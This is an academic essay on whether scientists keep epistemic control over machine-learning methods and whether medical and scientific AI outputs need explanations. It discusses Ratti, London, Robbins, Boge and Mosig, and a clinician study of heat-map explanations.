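In his chapter *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science* (2026), Ratti asks whether scientists lose control of their methods when they use machine learning. He adapts two conditions from the philosophical debate about what it takes for humans to have meaningful control over autonomous weapons. The tracking condition requires that a method respond to the standards of its field, and that scientists can establish that it does. The tracing condition requires that at least one scientist can explain,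 in the field's terms, how the method arrives at its results. The more fully a method meets these conditions, the more epistemic control scientists have over it.

Biologists have a lot of control over the polymerase chain reaction, a standard way of copying DNA. They can check each step against current benchmarks and explain how the steps led to the result. This makes problems easier to find, but it doesn't guarantee success, since a method that is easy to check can still be bad.

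Ratti gives two examples of machine learning errors that are hard to anticipate. A network may take a shortcut, such as classifying scans as cancerous based on non-medical information in the image. If people can't tell what the network relies on, they can't establish that it responds to medical standards, so tracking fails. In an adversarial attack, someone changes a few pixels too slightly for people to notice, and the network's performance drops. Such attacks are hard to foresee because the network's computation is too complex to follow, which is a failure of tracing.

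The two conditions help clarify what a saliency map could contribute, although the chapter is not about XAI methods. A map might show that LYNA's label depends on tumour cells and not on a pen mark, which would help with tracking. It would help less with tracing, because it doesn't show how the network turned those pixels into a label.

### Humphreys' worry about translation

Ratti's main opponent is the philosopher Paul Humphreys, who argued that computational science pushes people away from the centre of knowledge production. People design a network's architecture, but the computer constructs the details of its internal representations. Scientists can still evaluate these representations if they can translate them into the concepts of their field, but Humphreys thought that this translation is sometimes impossible with deep networks.

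In the SIR model, each variable stands for one thing. Ratti describes the representations in a deep network as distributed, meaning that many units together represent one feature and each unit helps represent many features. Humphreys added that some of these features may correspond to aspects of the world that people are not used to, or perhaps cannot interpret at all. Biologists could then have an accurate model without knowing what it represents.

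How often this happens is an empirical question. A network trained on tissue slides could well arrive at something like the outline of a cell nucleus, so the representations a computer constructs aren't necessarily alien. Ratti accepts that opacity is a problem but argues that Humphreys overstated how much control scientists lose.

### Explaining cancer and classifying tumours

Ratti's first objection is that opacity matters for some goals and not for others. He draws on a 2021 paper about cancer genomics that he wrote with López-Rubio. Molecular biologists often look for mechanistic explanations, which show how entities such as genes and proteins are organised and what they do to produce a phenomenon. Such an explanation has to be intelligible, and each part that biologists add makes it harder to grasp. Machine learning models, however, tend to perform better with more features. To turn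 a large model into a mechanistic explanation, biologists would have to match its components with biological entities, and the relations between the components with the organisation of a mechanism. López-Rubio and Ratti consider this impossible.

Biologists don't need any of this to classify tumours by their molecular characteristics. They can compare the model's classes with clinical and laboratory measurements to check whether the classes are coherent and pick out stable conditions. Ratti concludes that the tracking condition can hold for classification even when it fails for explanation.

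However, size may not be the main obstacle to explanation. Capriotti and Altman's classifier was almost as accurate with two inputs as with 51. The smaller version is easy to understand, but it still doesn't explain how a mutation causes cancer, because it provides a correlation between protein functions and cancer rather than a mechanism.

The claim about classification is also hard to reconcile with Ratti's example of shortcuts. A network that labels scans "cancer" because of non-medical information is only classifying, yet he counts it as a failure of tracking. Comparing its classes with other measurements would expose the shortcut only if the comparison included cases where the shortcut gives the wrong answer. Slides from a different laboratory, like those in LYNA's second test, are useful for this reason. Ratti also limits this part of his argument to tracking. Biologists who have confirmed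 that the classes make sense may still be unable to explain why the model put a particular tumour in one of them.

### Choices that people make

Ratti's other objection to Humphreys is that a machine learning system consists of more than its internal representations. People define the problem, collect the data, choose the type of model and decide how to test it, and these decisions depend on what they value. Often they first have to specify what a value means. Developers may agree that a system should use few resources, for instance, but they can measure this by running time or by the number of arithmetic operations or passes through the training data.

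Accuracy needs specifying too. A classifier's precision (P) is the proportion of its positive labels that are correct, and its recall (R) is the proportion of real positives that it finds. The F-beta measure, which Ratti uses as an example, combines them:

F = (1 + β²) × P × R / (β² × P + R)

Suppose one tumour classifier has a precision of 0.9 and a recall of 0.6, and another has a precision of 0.6 and a recall of 0.9. If β is 1, both have an F-score of 0.72. If β is 2, which gives more weight to recall, the first scores 0.64 and the second 0.82. If β is 0.5, the scores are reversed. Someone therefore has to decide whether missed tumours are worse than false alarms before using the formula to rank the classifiers.

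Values can also conflict. Developers who want medical data to represent the whole population may include records from an underserved area, but these records may have many gaps. They then have to choose between representative data and high-quality data.

Ratti is right that these choices keep people involved, and his 2022 work with Graves on explaining how developers build models starts from a similar idea. But controlling the design and the tests doesn't give a team control over what the network learns. A team can choose its data and its value of β carefully and still not notice that the network responds to pen marks. Ratti claims only that scientists have "at least partial epistemic control".

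### How a tool can change a field's goals

The last part of the chapter is about how machine learning, in turn, influences science. Ratti borrows from the philosopher Hans Radder the idea that a technology is "normative" if it works only when people behave in certain ways. To get good results from machine learning, scientists have to accept certain ideas about good science. In cancer genomics, Ratti argues, opaque models are useful for prediction and classification but not for mechanistic explanation, so biologists who adopt them come under pressure to put prediction first. He warns that excitement about machine learning can hide this shift, though he thinks all scientific methods probably have a similar influence.

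He writes that the shift is already well under way in biology, but he offers one main example and no measure of how biologists' goals have changed. Biologists can still look for mechanisms by other means when a tool can't explain them. In the 2024 draft, Termine and colleagues describe classifiers like Capriotti and Altman's as contributing to a larger search for the mechanisms that link mutations to cancer progression. The classifiers' predictions help researchers find explanations by picking out the mutations worth studying. The pressure is probably greater where laboratory work is slow and expensive and a good classification is enough to publish.

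Smaller changes are easier to find. The Utrecht researchers propose skipping the extra stain in most AI-assisted negative cases, which would change what counts as enough evidence that a lymph node is free of cancer. They have medical reasons for the proposal, but nobody would have made it in this form without the tool.

If integration can change a field's standards and goals, the commentary's account of it is incomplete. In the commentary, the pathologist's way of reasoning stays fixed, and explanations help the tool fit in and serve its purpose. But scientists could also make a tool fit by giving up the purposes it serves badly. For example, an opaque classifier would be well integrated into the work of a cancer biologist who no longer asked about mechanisms.

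## Whether AI outputs need explanations to be used in science and medicine

Biologists who can work well with an opaque classifier may not need an explanation of it, as long as it is accurate. The philosopher Alex John London defended this position for medicine in 2019, arguing that doctors need proof that a tool works and that insisting on an explanation as well can harm patients.

### London's case for tested accuracy

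London accepts that deep networks are opaque, that their developers don't build in a theory of the disease, and that the networks learn associations, which may not reflect causes. But he points out that the same is true of much ordinary medicine. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without knowing its mechanism, and it is still uncertain why lithium stabilises mood. Structural engineers can explain why a bridge will carry its load because they know most of the relevant causes. Doctors seldom know that much about a disease, so a careful trial is often better evidence than the theory behind a treatment.

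Plausible theories have also harmed patients. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they believed that removing as much tissue as possible would make breast cancer less likely to return. A series of trials showed that this was false. London argues that less accurate models carry similar risks. He considers a blanket preference for simpler models "a lethal prejudice" unless their benefits make up for their extra errors. He wants developers to state exactly what a tool is for, test it on data from varied settings, and compare it with current care in trials that measure clinically important outcomes.

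On London's reading of the pneumonia example, the model correctly ranks patients with asthma as less likely to die under standard care, and it becomes dangerous only if a hospital uses it to decide who needs that care. Its data could never have supported that use, and London would limit such tools to decisions they have been tested for. He adds that an interpretable model can encourage the same mistake, because doctors may mistake the associations they see in it for causes.

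Doctors can use an unexplainable AI tool without having to obey it. *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, a 2025 review, says that many arguments for explainability confuse unexplainable AI with automated decision making. In *Living with Uncertainty*, Peters (2024) argues that scientists who generalise from data always risk being wrong, even without AI, so some uncertainty about what determined an AI's output may be tolerable. But Peters does not fully side with London, since he also thinks that XAI can provide public reasons for accepting an opaque system's outputs.

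Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard (2022), in *The virtues of interpretable medical AI*, defend the preference for interpretable AI against the charge that it is a lethal prejudice. Ratti's best reply is probably that reliability is an average. A pathologist who knows that a classifier is right about 95 slides in 100 doesn't know whether the slide under the microscope is one of the other five. London could answer that a well-tested confidence score would help with this without an explanation. But a low score is only a reason to be careful, while a good explanation would also suggest what to check.

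### Explaining how a tool was built

Ratti and Mark Graves responded to London in a 2022 article. They agree that a tool has to pass strict tests, but think London's proposal solves a problem of regulation and not the problem of trust between doctors and AI. An individual doctor can't evaluate all the evidence about a tool, so an agency has to. They also question London's comparison of AI tools with drugs. Doctors treat patients with drugs, but use AI tools to assist their own work, as they use a stethoscope. Regulators assess a device's design as well as its performance.

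Ratti and Graves therefore ask developers to explain how they built a tool, from choosing the problem and collecting and preparing the data to developing, testing and deploying the model. Besides listing the technical steps, developers should give reasons for the choices that affect whether the tool serves its purpose, including the values behind them. For example, if a team training a model to recognise a rare disease includes far more patients with the disease than a normal sample would contain, it should say why.

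The choice of a performance measure shows why such reasons matter. Suppose a tool screens 10,000 people, of whom 100 have a disease. It finds 90 of them, a sensitivity of 90%, and correctly clears 9,405 of the 9,900 healthy people, a specificity of 95%. But it raises 495 false alarms, so only 90 of its 585 positive results are correct, a precision of about 15%. All three figures are accurate, and Ratti and Graves argue that there is no purely technical reason for choosing among such measures.

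This proposal uses the same distinction between effect and purpose as Ratti's commentary. In the pneumonia example, the effect is a risk score and the purpose is to direct care to the patients who need it most. The score fails to do this. Ratti and Graves write that documenting the design is the only way to discover the problem with the training data. That is too strong, since a doctor who sees how the model treats asthma could also discover it.

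The two kinds of explanation are useful to different people. A regulator assessing LYNA would want to know how its developers chose and labelled the slides, but a pathologist with one doubtful slide needs grounds for that slide's label. The proposals are most similar at the deployment stage, where Ratti and Graves ask developers to justify the tool's display. The display can make the tool easier or harder to integrate into clinical work, and it must not mislead users about what they are seeing. Ratti and Graves still consider worries about opaque algorithms justified, and they leave the relation between the two kinds of opacity to future work.

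### Outputs that people can check

The case for explanations looks weakest when people can check an output directly. In *When is Explainable AI Useful?*, Robbins (2025) gives the example of an algorithm that classifies a mole as cancerous. A doctor will order a biopsy anyway, so Robbins sees no ethical need to know why the algorithm chose that label.

However, this works only if someone does the check. If the algorithm classifies a mole as harmless, the doctor may not order a biopsy, and a missed cancer could go undetected. Checks also cost money and can be unpleasant for the patient. An explanation could help a doctor decide when a check is worthwhile, if the explanation is reliable.

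Mathematics is a cleaner test because a check can completely settle whether a result is correct. In July 2026, work with the AI model Claude Fable led to a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture. The conjecture concerns polynomial maps, which turn a list of complex numbers into another list of the same length using only addition and multiplication. The Jacobian determinant of such a map measures how it stretches volume near each point. If the determinant is a constant other than zero, the map is reversible near every point. According to the conjecture, the map must then also be reversible as a whole.

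The counterexample has a determinant of −2 everywhere, but sends three different points to (−1/4, 0, 0), so nobody can tell from this output which point it came from. Two of the points are (0, 0, −1/4) and (1, −3/2, 13/2). The third coordinate of the output is

2z₁ − 3z₁²z₂ − z₁³z₃

This is 0 for the first point and 2 + 4.5 − 6.5 = 0 for the second. The other coordinates take a little longer. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026) also verified the result with a computer proof checker in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*.

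The mathematician Terence Tao was not satisfied with the check. In his blog post *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), he calls the verification extremely quick but writes that the formula looks like a "massive miracle". More than a thousand coefficients in the determinant have to cancel, and the map has far fewer coefficients to adjust.

Tao's explanation starts with multiplying a linear polynomial by a quadratic one, which gives a cubic. A typical cubic is a product of three linear factors, and any of them could have been the linear polynomial, so three different pairs give the same cubic. But if the linear and quadratic polynomials share no root, a small change to them moves each root only slightly, and it remains clear which root belongs to which polynomial. Once a further condition fixes the scale of the two polynomials, multiplication is therefore reversible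 locally but not globally.

Tao gets the counterexample by restricting this multiplication to a three-dimensional slice. Slices come in essentially three types, and only one is equivalent to ordinary three-dimensional space. Tao can verify this by calculation but says he has no completely satisfactory geometric explanation. *Jacobian Conjecture*, by Zepeda-Rodriguez, Kreinovich and Nguyen, explains which combinations of variables appear in the counterexample, but not their coefficients.

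Whether the output needed an explanation depends on what people want to use it for. Checking it was enough to refute the conjecture. Mathematicians who want to know why the conjecture fails, or to look for similar examples, need something like Tao's account. This supports Ratti's view that a correct output may not achieve everything people want from it. But Tao explained the map, not the AI model, without knowing how Fable arrived at the map. Mathematicians integrated this result into their field by doing more mathematics, without using any XAI method.

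Laboratory tests can play a similar role in biology. Suppose a model proposes 100 new proteins that should attach to a certain target, and 10 of them do. Researchers can identify those 10 by testing, without knowing why the model proposed them. But the tests don't show why the other 90 failed or how researchers could design a better protein themselves. Boge and Mosig (2025), in *Put it to the Test*, describe a similar limit in AlphaFold2, whose predictions don't include the mechanism of protein folding.

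### Whether an explanation is true of the model

An explanation that serves these further purposes should also be accurate, and Robbins doubts that anyone can establish the accuracy of explanations from post hoc methods. Developers use machine learning to find patterns that people can't put into words, so an explanation in human terms is like a translation from a language nobody can read. Someone who knows no German can't judge a claim that a German sentence means "have a nice day".

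The problem is most serious for outputs that people can't check. For example, nobody can verify that an algorithm has picked the best candidate for a job, so a hiring committee would need to evaluate its reasons. But an explanation method might indicate that race played no part even though the model relied on a combination of other features that nobody would recognise as a proxy for race. Robbins describes this as placing one opaque process on top of another, and recommends avoiding black-box models wherever interpretability is required.

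But people can test a translation without knowing the language. If a translator says that a sign on a door means "push", they can check by pushing the door. Researchers can likewise change the features listed as important in an explanation and see whether the model's output changes. Boge and Mosig describe how particle physicists suspected that a network had learned certain physical quantities from its data. Adding these quantities to the data hardly improved the network's performance, but removing the information about them ruined it. This was good evidence of what the network had learned, although it didn't show how the network stored or used the information. Such tests don't fully answer Robbins, because researchers can only test for features they have thought of.

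Boge and Mosig argue that XAI outputs can help scientists understand the world if scientists treat the resulting explanations as hypotheses and test them. They use a measure of how well a hypothesis H explains new evidence E, which depends on how probable H is with and without that evidence:

Explanatory power = [P(H | E) − P(H | not E)] / [P(H | E) + P(H | not E)]

The result lies between −1 and 1. In a good test, the favoured hypothesis explains the evidence well and its rival would explain the absence of that evidence.

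In one of their examples, a network classified tissue images and an activation map highlighted regions of them. The network might have been responding to tumour in those regions, or only to bright pixels. The researchers located the tumour independently by staining the tissue, and the results agreed with the map. Suppose the two hypotheses were equally likely beforehand, and the chance of agreement was 90% under the tumour hypothesis and 10% under the brightness hypothesis. Agreement then raises the probability of the tumour hypothesis to 90%, while disagreement would have lowered it to 10%. The explanatory power of the tumour hypothesis is the difference between these two probabilities divided by their sum, (0.9 − 0.1) / (0.9 + 0.1) = 0.8.

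These numbers are invented, and the result depends heavily on them. If the tumours in these images happened to be bright, the stain would match the map under either hypothesis. The explanatory power would then be 0, and the test would show that the map points to tumours but not that the network recognises them. Boge and Mosig also acknowledge that this example helps us understand the model, not cancer.

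Their best example of learning about the world comes from a 2021 pharmacology study in which Feldmann and colleagues trained models to predict which chemical compounds act on two biological targets instead of one. They used Shapley values, which estimate how much each feature contributes to a prediction by comparing predictions with and without it. For some compounds, the important features together formed the structure of caffeine. This suggested that caffeine, as part of a larger molecule, causes the compound to act on both targets. They searched the literature and found an earlier study of different compounds that contained caffeine and also acted on two targets.

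The example shows how an explanation can lead to a hypothesis about chemistry, but the test was fairly weak because the researchers looked for existing evidence instead of running a new experiment that could have proved them wrong. A few compounds in their data contained caffeine but acted on only one target, and the models misclassified almost all of them. These errors are good evidence that the models relied on caffeine, but also show that caffeine alone isn't enough to make a compound act on more than one target. Boge and Mosig suggest a stronger test, in which chemists would alter the caffeine structure and see whether the effect disappears.

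Robbins could accept all of this, since he thinks an explanation may be useful as a "hypothesis generator" even if it doesn't match the model perfectly. He therefore disagrees with Boge and Mosig less than it first appears, and mostly about decisions concerning individual people, where there is seldom time for a follow-up experiment. Ratti's best reply is to propose testing the explanation method beforehand, by measuring on many slides how often the highlighted cells really affect the label. This would give pathologists the error rates that Ratti, following Watson, says are missing.

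*In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI* argues that even approximate explanations can improve users' understanding of an AI system, help clinicians justify their decisions and make teams of clinicians and AI more accurate. Researchers can test the claim about team accuracy directly.

### Whether explanations help clinicians

In *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues (2025) asked nine sonographers and one obstetric registrar to estimate fetal age from ultrasound images of the head. The participants judged 65 images at each of three stages, first alone, then with a model's prediction, and finally with the prediction and an explanation. At least 24 hours passed between stages. The explanations used heat maps to show which parts of the image resembled parts of training images.

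| Information available | Average error |
|---|---|
| Image only | 23.5 days |
| Image and prediction | 15.7 days |
| Image, prediction and explanation | 14.3 days |

The predictions clearly helped, but the further improvement of 1.4 days with explanations was not statistically significant (p = 0.6). The model's own average error was 9.4 days, so the participants would have done better by copying its predictions. This supports London's view, since most of the benefit came from an accurate prediction and the participants lost some of it by relying too little on the model.

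Individual results also varied widely around the average. Six participants improved when they received explanations, two of them by 7.1 days, and four did worse, by up to 4.6 days. One of those who improved most said that seeing where the model was looking had increased their trust and understanding, and their agreement with the model rose from 49% to 98%. Another participant lost interest in the model because of the explanations and stopped revealing its predictions. Their agreement fell from 97% to 69%, and their error rose by 4.4 days. A third agreed with the model on every image, with or without explanations, and shared London's view that proven accuracy was all the explanation they needed.

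Participants who found the explanations helpful tended to be the ones who improved. But nothing Nicolson and colleagues knew about the participants before the final stage, such as age or experience, predicted who would benefit. Confidence rose slightly with explanations, from 3.33 to 3.39 on a five-point scale, but trust in the model did not. On average, participants moved 65% of the way from their original estimate to the model's when they had no explanations and 71% when they did, but the difference was not significant.

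With only ten people, the study can't show that explanations have no effect. The 95% confidence interval for the average change runs from an improvement of about 4.5 days to a worsening of about 1.7 days. If the true benefit were 1.4 days and other clinicians varied as much as these, researchers would need about 80 participants for an 80% chance of detecting it. Everyone received explanations last, and no group repeated the task without them, so practice could account for some of the improvement. Some of the differences between individuals are probably due to chance.

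The task was also unusual because sonographers normally estimate a fetus's age by comparing measurements, such as head circumference, with a growth chart, not by eye. None of the participants had used heat maps for image analysis before. Nicolson and colleagues suspect that the explanations didn't match the way clinicians reason. One participant found the explanations confusing because the highlighted areas often seemed unrelated to the image.

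Ratti's best reply is that explanations are a poor interface when they don't use the sonographers' own concepts, so he could expect them to help only some sonographers. But he can't explain away every disappointing result this way, or no evidence could count against his view. A fairer test would compare these explanations with ones based on familiar landmarks and measurements. If the familiar ones didn't help more, that would be evidence against his view.

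Other studies give mixed results. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a 2026 review, describes an experiment in which explanations made clinicians better at accepting correct recommendations and rejecting incorrect ones. But it also found that some clinicians relied too much on AI, particularly when explanations seemed very reassuring. Nicolson and colleagues cite a study of antidepressant choices in which explanations of wrong predictions made clinicians' decisions worse. *Who Is the Surgeon Now*, a review of AI in orthopaedics, warns that a model can "look explainable" while relying on features unrelated to the fracture. It suggests that telling clinicians when a prediction is uncertain may matter more than a post hoc explanation.

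Clinicians' stated preferences are a poor guide to these effects. *Clinician Trust and Human Factors in AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support* reports that 79% of survey respondents agreed that understanding how AI produces its outputs increases trust, yet the sonographers' trust didn't increase when they received explanations. Rahman et al. (2026) found that explainability is important for clinicians' initial trust in a tool but matters less as they gain experience with it. These findings don't count against Ratti's view, because he never made trust the goal of explanations.

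Usefulness also depends on the audience and the purpose, as Nyrup and Robinson argue. Räz, Pahud De Mortanges and Reyes (2025), in *Explainable AI in medicine*, describe a patient who arrives at hospital with a stroke. A tool can quickly highlight a blocked artery at the front of the brain, but it saves the neuroradiologist no time, because she still has to check the smaller branches and the arteries at the back. In an emergency, a short phrase may be a better explanation than a detailed one that delays treatment. Later, the staff planning the patient's recovery may want much more detail.
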